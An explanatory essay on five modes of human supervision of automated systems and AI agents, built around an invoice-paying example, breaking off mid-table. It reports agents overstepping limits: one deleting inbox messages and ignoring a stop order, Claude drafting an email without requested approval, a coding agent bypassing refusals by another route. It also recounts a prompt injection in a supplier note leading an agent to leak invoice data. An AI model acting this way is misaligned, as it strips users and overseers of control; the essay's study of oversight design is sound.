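# Approval, monitoring, exception handling, override and intent-setting: five ways for people to supervise automated systems

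## The five modes and the ideas behind them

Human supervision of automation is the work people do when a machine carries out a task but a person is still responsible for the result. Engineers have studied it since the 1960s in aircraft, ships, undersea vehicles, power stations, chemical plants and factories. AI agents have renewed interest in the subject. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that can send messages, change files or spend money without a person carrying out each step.

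Engineers call this kind of supervision supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, apply the term to a person who gives a computer its starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer senses the state of the task and acts on what it senses. The name comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives staff a general directive and the staff turn it into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the supervisor follows the work depends on how good the staff are. The simplest case Sheridan and Hennessy give is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and pushes the button that reopens the closing doors.

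A clerk who must countersign every bank transfer is also a supervisor, but no money moves if the clerk does nothing, whereas the lift doors close even if the operator does nothing. Supervisory arrangements also differ in who may start an action and when the person gets involved. A mode is a standing arrangement that settles all three matters, and five modes cover most cases: approval, monitoring, exception handling, override and intent-setting.

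### One agent in five modes

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays the several hundred invoices it receives by e-mail each month. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, chooses a payment date and sends an instruction to the bank. A finance officer is responsible for the account. One day, an invoice for €9,200 arrives from a supplier the company has used for years, but with a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have got into its e-mail.

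Under approval, the agent prepares each payment and waits for the officer's consent before starting the transfer. If the officer doesn't respond, the agent sends nothing. When the officer is on holiday, this blocks payments to honest suppliers as well as to the thief. Aviation researchers call this mode management by consent.

Under monitoring, a payment goes through if the officer does nothing, instead of being held. The agent starts each payment itself while the officer watches a running list of the payments. The €9,200 leaves the account unless the officer notices the changed number and intervenes in time.

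The officer then overrides the agent by stopping the payment, reversing it, or sending a corrected one by hand. A person decides whether and when to override, and otherwise the agent carries on. Override fits awkwardly in the list because it is more a power than a way of working. Nobody overrides all day, and the power is of little use to an officer who hasn't noticed a problem. Software can also override a person, as when the payment software blocks the officer from paying the same invoice twice.

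With exception handling, the agent pays routine invoices alone and passes selected ones to the officer. A changed account number is an obvious reason to pass one on. The officer comes in only when called, and silence has two meanings, since the invoices that the agent has passed on wait for an answer while all the others go out. A great deal then rests on the selection: an invoice that the agent wrongly takes for routine never reaches the officer. (The aviation term "management by exception" is wider. It takes in any scheme where automation acts unless a person intervenes, and so covers monitoring with override as well.)

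In intent-setting, the officer writes down what the agent should aim at and what it may not do before it pays anything: pay on the last day that avoids a late fee, keep at least €40,000 in the account, and pay only known suppliers at account numbers already on file. The agent then starts and times each payment within those terms, which still apply if the officer says nothing more. The rule about account numbers stops the €9,200 payment. If the officer had not thought of that rule, the agent would have made the payment while following every written instruction.

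### Levels, roles and stages

An influential answer to the question of how much to leave to the machine came from work under water. By the 1970s divers were reaching depths beyond which they risked their lives, and nobody could build a robot able to do varied jobs on the sea bed alone. What engineers could build was a remotely controlled vehicle with cameras, mechanical arms and some help from a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the control of such vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later shortened the list to roughly the form that people now quote:

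1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
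9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program judges that it should.
10. It decides and does everything, and takes no account of the person.

If the person doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Suppose the agent sends the officer a payment request at noon on Friday, after the officer has left for the weekend. At level 5, the supplier goes unpaid until Monday. At level 6, with a veto period that ends at five o'clock, the payment goes through on Friday. At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

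Approval is level 5, and monitoring with override sits at about levels 6 and 7. Exception handling has no single level, because the agent handles most invoices at level 7 or 8 and a few at level 5. Intent-setting falls outside the list, because the list begins with a task somebody has already defined. Researchers have since disagreed about whether levels help people design systems, but they remain a useful vocabulary for consent and veto.

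Sheridan also described supervision from the person's side, as a cycle of five roles. Sheridan and Hennessy call them planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning; others write "teaching" for instructing. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, applies the cycle to a flight. When an air traffic controller clears the crew to a new altitude, they plan which autopilot mode and entries to use, then teach the autopilot by entering the target. They monitor the displays to check that the aircraft does what they expect, and intervene if it does not. Afterwards they learn something that they carry over to the next clearance.

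Each role can go wrong in its own way. Pilots plan badly when they misunderstand how the automation will respond. A teaching error is typically a wrong altitude or waypoint. Crews enter some of the data before the aircraft leaves its stand, so the mistake may have no effect until hours into the flight. A monitoring error is a failure to notice a deviation. Pilots who do notice one may still fail to intervene well because they cannot tell why it happened or what would correct it. A pilot who learns the wrong lesson continues to misunderstand the system, which makes the next plan worse. Finding the cause of a fault is a big enough task that Sheridan, in *Automation*, treats diagnosing as a separate function, bringing the total to six.

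Planning and teaching together make up intent-setting, monitoring matches the mode of the same name, and intervening corresponds to override. Approval has no role of its own in the cycle. Exception handling appears only among the reasons a pilot may have to intervene, where Olson lists a machine's request for assistance alongside a finished task and undesired behaviour. A pilot only has to respond to a request, but has to notice undesired behaviour before intervening. No mode corresponds to learning, which is what the finance officer does on realising, after a month of held invoices, that one of the limits is too tight.

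Parasuraman and colleagues ask how much each part of a task is automated, rather than how much the task is automated as a whole. They divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, from not at all to completely. The ground proximity warning system in an airliner measures the aircraft's height, works out whether it is about to hit the ground, and sounds an alarm. It automates the first two stages almost fully and leaves the flying to the pilot. A standing order at a bank, by contrast, pays the rent on the first of every month with no person involved, but gathers and analyses no information. Researchers use the phrase "degree of automation" for the combination of how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has at each.

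Approval covers at least two different jobs when it is examined by stages. In one company, the officer opens the invoice, compares it with the order, and then approves it. In another, the officer approves on the basis of one line on a screen stating that the invoice matches the order. Both companies are at level 5, but in the second the agent has done all the gathering and analysis, and the officer has nothing to check its account against. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes what people do and does not merely take work away from them, as when an officer who once read invoices now reads summaries.

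### How recent schemes line up with the five modes

Designers of AI agents have begun to propose their own schemes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role. The user is an operator when the agent only helps on demand, and a collaborator when both plan and work and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives direction and preferences to an agent that leads the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past alone, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a less capable one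 run alone on a narrow job.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer between a robot's planning program and its moving machinery. The layer holds the permission rules and supports five authority modes. "Approval-required" means a person confirms an action beforehand, and "approval-on-escalation" requires this only in high-risk situations. "Interrupt-enabled" lets a person pause or stop the robot at any time, "takeover-enabled" lets them take direct control, and "review-only" limits them to inspecting what the robot has done.

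General guidance on AI agents in 2026 uses looser terms. It distinguishes approval checkpoints, with a person "in the loop"; monitoring, with a person "on the loop"; batch review, in which a person checks many actions together; and AI-assisted oversight, in which other AI systems do part of the checking.

| Mode | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | General guidance on agents, 2026 | Qin and colleagues: authority mode for robots |
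|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Operator, for actions the agent suggests; approver, for consequential actions only | In-the-loop approval checkpoint | Approval-required |
| Monitoring | Observer; also part of the collaborator's role | On-the-loop monitoring | Implied by interrupt-enabled |
| Exception handling | Approver, when the agent meets an obstacle | No term of its own | Approval-on-escalation |
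| Override | Collaborator (takes over); consultant (pauses); observer (off-switch only) | Separate rules on stopping an agent | Interrupt-enabled; takeover-enabled |
| Intent-setting | Partly the consultant; partly the approver, who lists in advance what needs consent | Separate rules on permissions | None of the five; environment profiles do this work |
| No counterpart | The user's own share of the work, as operator or collaborator | Batch review; AI-assisted oversight | Review-only |

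The word "approver" is the most likely to mislead. Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at their second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent makes most decisions alone and the user is idle for long stretches. That role is exception handling with a few approvals added. Approval of every action belongs to the "operator" role at the other end of their scale, where the agent may suggest an action but does not execute it until the user agrees.

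The power to override also changes unevenly from one level to the next. The collaborator can take over the work at any moment. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take control, and the observer can only shut everything down. If a company changed the role of the person supervising its invoice agent from collaborator to observer, that person could no longer correct an individual payment, only stop all of them.

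Batch review and review-only are not among the five modes because the person comes in after the action, too late to affect it. They belong with Sheridan's role of learning. AI-assisted oversight concerns who does the checking, and could be part of any of the five modes. Intent-setting is missing from the robot list because Qin and colleagues cover it separately, in what they call environment profiles. A profile for simulation requires no human approval and relaxes the limits on force. A profile for a space shared with people restricts where the robot may move and requires consent before some actions. The robot's planner is the same in both.

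Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that placing every agent on a single ladder of autonomy hides what most affects its usefulness and risk. They separate the authority that someone has delegated to the agent, how long its goals, memory and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. The invoice agent supports their argument. Under the same approval rule, it can do little harm if it works on a test copy of the accounts, but a lot if it has a permanent login to the live bank account. A mode describes the person's role, but not how much damage a wrong answer, or no answer, would do.

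### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Much discussion of human supervision uses only two phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person in the loop must act before the system can continue, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. Both phrases refer to a control loop, in which a machine senses, acts and senses again.

But Sheridan and Hennessy draw three loops in the supervisor's own cycle. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at very short intervals, intervening and giving new instructions at longer ones, and learning and replanning at the longest. An officer who reads through the month's payments and then tightens the spending limit is outside the fastest loop but inside the slowest. Calling this officer simply "out of the loop" would be wrong, and "in the loop" would greatly overstate their involvement.

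The phrases also cover arrangements that the three questions distinguish. "In the loop" fits both an officer who countersigns six hundred payments a month and one who answers four calls for help. "On the loop" fits someone who watches payments go out live and can stop them, but people also use it loosely for someone who opens the log on Friday, after the bank has sent everything. Either label could apply to a payment that goes out at five o'clock unless the officer objects, although the effect of the officer's silence is clear. There is no good label for a person who sets the limits and then goes home. Zhu and Cai warn, about "on the loop" in particular, that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control.

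### Several modes in one system

Few working systems use only one mode. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent from 2025, combined approval and monitoring with fixed limits set by the developer rather than the user. It asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declined some high-risk tasks.

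Qin and colleagues describe a similar mixture for a robot that fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. The robot may drive to the object and locate it without asking. Their software layer also lets it grasp the object, but reduces the force and speed first. If a person walks into the area, the layer pauses the robot and refers the case to a human supervisor, and the work resumes once the area is clear. The scenario is a constructed example, and they tested the framework only in simulation. It does show how modes can change within one task, and that the layer can make an action safer instead of refusing it.

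The finance officer could build something similar. The agent pays only suppliers on a list, and never more than €50,000 in a day. Any payment above €5,000 waits for the officer's consent. Smaller payments go out while the officer watches, and the officer can stop them until the bank's evening cut-off. The agent also checks with the officer whenever an account number has changed, whatever the sum. The €9,200 invoice meets two of these rules, because it is above €5,000 and has a new account number. The officer is more likely to telephone the supplier if the request mentions the new account number than if it says only that the payment is above €5,000, in which case the officer may just glance at the amount.

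Every such mixture includes intent-setting, since someone has to choose the €5,000 threshold. A thief who learns the threshold can send two invoices for €4,600 instead of one for €9,200, and if the rule about account numbers is missing, both will fall under monitoring instead of approval.

Where the boundary should lie depends on how much harm a delay would do. A finance department has good reason to require human consent for its largest payments, because a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, nuclear power plants instead left the first response to extreme faults to automatic safeguards, which inserted boron rods and injected coolant at once. Operators followed up afterwards, and managed only the less threatening faults entirely themselves.

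## Approval: nothing happens until a person agrees

The first argument for approval is that the officer can refuse a wrong payment before any money has moved. Stopping an agent that is already at work is less certain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

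Approval also lets the person responsible for a system refuse its actions. An airline captain has legal and moral responsibility for the flight, yet some cockpit systems can block the captain's commands. Olson calls responsibility without authority a double bind, and cites research from several fields in which it led to poor operation. Management by consent gives the captain that authority. It also keeps the captain involved, because the captain has to find out what the automation is about to do before consenting to it.

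A system can also make responsibility clear without approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use AI agents to run large computations on shared machines. Every agent runs under the scientist's identity, so any job it submits is recorded as the scientist's, whether or not the scientist agreed to it. Approval adds evidence that the scientist knew about the job, though how much they knew depends on what the approval request contained.

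### What pilots preferred

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the main reason they gave was control. Their experience may have contributed to this preference, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many had found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both.

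But pilots leaned towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. That seems reasonable, because a request for consent takes up attention when the pilot has least to spare. Hurried consent is probably also worth less. In research that Olson reviews, people under time pressure used less of the available information, examined it less thoroughly and tended to stick to one strategy.

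These answers cover only what pilots want. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots would notice bad proposals when asked to consent to them.

### From proposal to record

An approval has six steps. The agent proposes an action, and the system holds it, shows the person evidence and receives the person's decision. The system then checks that the action about to run is the one the person approved, and records the result.

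The designer must decide how much a single approval covers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a checkpoint as a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The definition does not specify how much work lies between two checkpoints. A coding agent may ask for approval before every command. Pegasus AI Studio asks before submitting each workflow, and one workflow that Thareja and colleagues ran contained 350 jobs. The finance officer could approve single invoices, a day's batch, or the agent's plan for the month. Approving a monthly plan comes close to intent-setting.

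Approving work in small units means many interruptions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Large units save clicks, but a bad invoice is easier to miss in a batch of forty. A mistake early in a long task can also spoil everything after it, which is why people in an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished work.

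The hold has to be outside the agent's control. The safety researcher had asked for approval, but only in an instruction the agent could ignore. The hold must also cover every route to the same effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. For the invoice agent, the natural place for the hold is the payment software or the bank, since all outgoing money must pass through them.

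The system does not act while a request is unanswered, but the designer has to decide how long the request stays open. If the officer answers a Friday request on Monday, the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice in the meantime, or the balance may have fallen. If requests expire after a day, the agent has to prepare a new one from current facts. The system can also send unanswered requests to a deputy. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This saves time, but the action goes ahead unless the user stops it, which makes it the veto of level 6 rather than approval.

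The reviewer is usually the person who set the task. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Olson reports that when one pilot confirms what another has entered, the pair catch relatively few errors, because both understand the situation in much the same way. A colleague who deals with suppliers by telephone would probably help the officer more than another person reading the same screen.

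Another AI system can also review requests, but users need to know when that happens. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and saw Claude create an e-mail draft without asking. When they asked about this, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to ensure that they would decide every time.

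A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the officer refuses to pay €9,200 to a new account and the agent sends two payments of €4,600 instead, it has complied only with the literal refusal.

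The details of an action can change after a person approves it but before it runs. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that ties each approval to the exact proposal the person saw. The payment software could do the same by storing the payee, account number, amount and date with the officer's approval, then comparing them with the transfer just before sending it. If even one digit of the account number differs, the approval no longer applies and the officer gets a new request.

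The system in *Janus* also saves the evidence before the action takes effect, in a signed log that an outsider can check later, so nobody can write a justification afterwards. The evidence can still be false. In tests on loan payments, the system refused every loan that the AI model had declared to be outside its mandate, but it paid seven others because the model's declaration had understated the request.

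### Standing permissions

A person who is asked the same question repeatedly may want to give a permanent answer. Some of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner survey offer a choice of "always", "once" and "never", as mobile phones do. After an "always" or "never", the system no longer asks for approval of that class of actions and instead treats the answer as a limit set in advance.

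Yan compared such rules with approval of each action. The experiment put 113 people who did not work in software in charge of an AI assistant for a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. (In a third group, a model reviewed the actions and passed ten of them to the user.)

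The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But the average total time, including the time people spent setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant the assistant still had to request approval in those cases. The group with rules also let through more of the unrequested actions than the group that approved each action, mostly by agreeing to them when the assistant asked.

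A simulated day with no real money at stake can't show how people would manage rules over months, and Yan expects the savings to grow because people set the rules only once. The categories were also so broad that "never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from booking a ride the user needed. Breadth doesn't fully explain why people chose "ask", however. For private information, 23 of the 35 people in the group chose it even though every action in that category was unrequested. They had no way of knowing that "never" wouldn't have blocked anything they had requested.

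Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, lets a user ask in ordinary language to give an agent access to the calendar for July, then check and edit the formal permission it produces. Yan proposes that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could suggest a rule for that recipient alone. The user needs to consider that suggestion before answering it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A third of the people who answered their questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time.

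A standing permission also has to be easy to withdraw. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Overlapping permissions make withdrawal harder. In *AC4A*, removing one permission may not end the access if another still covers it, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps. Suppose the officer has allowed all payments to one supplier and, separately, all payments under €5,000. If the officer withdraws the supplier permission, the system will still pay that supplier's invoices under €5,000 without asking.

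### What a request should contain

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user said not to send.

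They draw four principles from such cases. A request should repeat the user's original instruction word for word. It should give the exact action, and the system should check again if any detail changes after the review. It should state in one place the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps. Finally, the reviewer should be able to check every claim against the events behind it, and the request should mark any missing evidence. Salerno and colleagues would add that the request should state whether the action can be undone, and how.

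Suppose the invoice agent may update supplier records by itself. On Tuesday it reads the e-mail with the new bank details and changes the supplier's file. On Wednesday the officer receives this request:

> Pay invoice 2291 from Brandt Paper, €9,200? The invoice matches the purchase order, and the account number matches the supplier file.

All of this is true. The account number matches the file because the agent put it there the day before. An officer who approves the payment has checked nothing that a thief would need to get past. A better request would look like this:

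> Your instruction: "Check with me before paying an account number that has changed."
>
> Action: send €9,200 to Brandt Paper, account ending 4417, at 16:00 today, for invoice 2291.
>
> Effect: this would be the first payment to that account. The number came from an e-mail on Monday, and the agent copied it into the supplier file on Tuesday. Earlier payments went to the account ending 0862.
>
> Evidence: e-mail, purchase order, delivery record, changes to the supplier file. There is no record that anyone has confirmed the new number with the supplier.
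>
> Undoing it: you can cancel until 16:00. After that, you may not be able to recover the money.

The longer request does not label the payment as fraud, since neither the agent nor the software can know whether it is. Hossain and colleagues likewise leave the judgement to the reviewer. The line about missing confirmation shows the officer that the next step is to ring the supplier, using a number from an old invoice rather than the one in the e-mail.

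The officer also has to trust the description of the effect, and a confidently stated mistake in it could do more harm than no description at all. Hossain and colleagues' design therefore takes the description from a separate record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. An agent that had mistaken a thief's e-mail for a genuine one would report that the account number was correct.

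### When approval is worth the delay

A fuller request takes longer to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four different screens. The median decision took 16 seconds with a short description of the action, 39 seconds with a complete chronological log, and 33 seconds with the same facts organised around the action's effect. For 600 invoices a month, 16 seconds each adds up to about 2.7 hours of work, and 33 seconds each to 5.5 hours.

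The wait for approval is usually a bigger problem than the time the officer spends reading the request. A request that takes half a minute to answer may sit in the officer's inbox all weekend, and meanwhile the company may miss a discount or a delivery. If the agent can't do anything else until it has the answer, everything queued behind the request is delayed too.

Approval therefore suits actions that are infrequent and hard to reverse, when there is time to wait. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, nearly all respondents were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. Interviewees also considered whether they could recover from a mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup.

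The reviewer should also have access to information that the system lacks. The officer can phone the supplier, or may remember hearing that it was changing banks. Without that information, the delay achieves little. Olson expects that pilots who cannot judge what a machine is doing will either accept its actions blindly or interfere when it is right.

Pegasus AI Studio applies several of these conditions at once. Its agents can read logs and documents freely, and edit files in the user's project and data folders. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires consent, because a changed settings file could loosen the agent's own permissions. Every workflow submission also requires consent, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not yet let any class of action run fully automatically. Their case studies have no comparison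 group, so they show that such a policy is workable but not how much harm it prevents.

### Trying the action on a copy first

Some of the delay is avoidable if the agent's changes can be discarded. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper for coding agents. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command in the workspace and withholds the output from the agent. A reviewer, in this case another AI model, then receives a short report of which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and what connections it attempted. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

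The reviewer judges an effect that has already happened instead of predicting one. This matters because a command that clears out old build files may delete only those files in one project but the entire source code in another. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on tasks where a harmless-looking command set off a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

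If the agent works on a copy, a person also doesn't need to approve every step. Wu and colleagues describe another system, YoloFS, in which the agent works on a staged version of the files and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent. The agent never has to wait mid-task, and the person reviews the result rather than a series of planned actions.

The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Caper cuts off outgoing network access during the trial because a snapshot cannot bring back data that has left the machine. A snapshot cannot reverse a bank transfer either. The invoice agent could still post the €9,200 to a copy of the accounts and show the officer that the balance would fall below €40,000, but that trial would not reveal who owns the new bank account.

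## Monitoring and override: the system acts while a person can stop it

Approval makes every supplier wait so that the officer can catch a few bad invoices. If the agent instead pays each invoice when it is due while the officer watches, honest suppliers get their money on time. The officer can also give more time to invoices that look wrong. Checking a changed account number for two minutes takes about as long as checking seven or eight routine bills for sixteen seconds each.

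To stop a bad payment in time, an officer needs both the information that monitoring provides and the authority to override the system. An officer who has a perfect live list of payments but no way to reach the bank can't stop any of them.

### What people do as they gain experience

Many users of coding agents choose to move from approval towards monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks for approval before each action by default but lets users switch these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

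More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic believes new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

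Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data also don't show whether users interrupted when they should have. An interruption rate of 9% would be excellent if 9% of turns went wrong and users stopped exactly those, but poor if 20% went wrong. Nobody has counted the mistakes that users let through. Not every interruption prevents harm, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already had enough help.

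Part of the rise may come from how Anthropic counts. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but one who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt instead. The total amount of correction could therefore have stayed the same, or even fallen. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, published by The Decoder, reports that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns proceed without intervening.

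Anthropic has some evidence about results from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the product was improving over the same months, so we can't conclude from these figures that lighter supervision did no harm. Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch in software, because a developer can run the code, test it and compare it with the old version before releasing it. The finance officer can't send a payment as a test without risking losing the money to a thief.

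People supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

### What there is to watch

The officer could watch the agent's actions, their outcomes, the agent's reasoning or long-term trends.

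Watching actions gives the earliest warning, but an agent can act faster than a person can follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites. Such agents commonly show the written plan in one panel and the live browser in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

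Outcomes are easier to judge but arrive later, and a bad one may look like a good one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect or because they misread the evidence. Paying the €9,200 to a thief would be a silent defect. The bank would accept the transfer and the accounts would show the invoice as paid, so nothing would look wrong until the real supplier asked for its money.

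An agent's stated reasoning can expose a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it. For example, the officer might read that the new account number has been confirmed and know that it hasn't. But an agent's explanation does not always match the process that produced its action, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a payment is sound.

Trends reveal problems that no single payment would, but only after the money has gone. If the share of payments going to new accounts doubles in a month, the officer should find out why, even if each payment looked ordinary.

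Few people review everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who supervised agents mainly by spot-checking and rules of thumb. Random spot checks are much better at finding a recurring fault than a single theft. If the officer inspects 30 of the month's 600 payments at random, a single theft has a 5% chance of being among them. But if the agent has a fault that affects 60 of the payments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is about 96%.

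An alarm directs the officer's attention to suspect payments, so catching them depends less on chance. Unlike in exception handling, the payment goes ahead while the alarm sounds. Suppose 3 of the 600 payments are bad, and the alarm goes off for all three and for 5% of the good ones. The officer gets about 33 alarms, of which 30 are false. Checking those is far less work than checking all 600 payments, but it works only if the officer still takes the alarms seriously after twenty false ones.

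Preparation also helps. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revised plans with their agents before the work began and configured the agents to prevent expected mistakes. Someone who has helped write the plan can compare the agent's actions with it.

### A quicker display, and more confidence in wrong answers

Most agents show their supervisor a trace, a running record of steps, explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and each had 12 participants from a large technology firm.

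In the first study, people ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only half of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the trace's record that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the browser showed only two. Participants found the traces long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

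Shorter summaries brought a different problem, because people who used them often accepted wrong answers. In the second study, participants judged finished work with the help of a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the price there. The percentages are only a rough guide because the tasks differed between the displays.

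For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

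One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so they also appeared beside requirements it had wrongly recorded as complete. The study had 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Participants reviewed finished runs, had about five minutes for each and could redo the task themselves in a browser. Someone watching a live agent would have to find the error before it took effect, and would probably do worse.

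For the invoice agent, a display that drew attention to what the agent had assumed or failed to find would be more useful than a row of green ticks beside "supplier known", "amount matches" and "account on file". The ticks would be quick to read, but they would also reassure the officer about the €9,200 payment, because the agent itself had put the new account on file. Participants in the studies particularly liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

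### Ways to override, and what they need

Once the officer has noticed a problem, there are five ways to intervene.

| Form of override | What the officer does | When it no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | Cancels a payment during a fixed delay before it starts | The delay ends before the officer looks |
| Pause | Holds the agent where it is, so that it can continue later | The bank already has the payment and continues to process it |
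| Stop | Ends the agent's work and cuts off its access | The work is half done, and nobody knows which half |
| Takeover | Does the rest of the task by hand | The officer doesn't know what the agent has already done |
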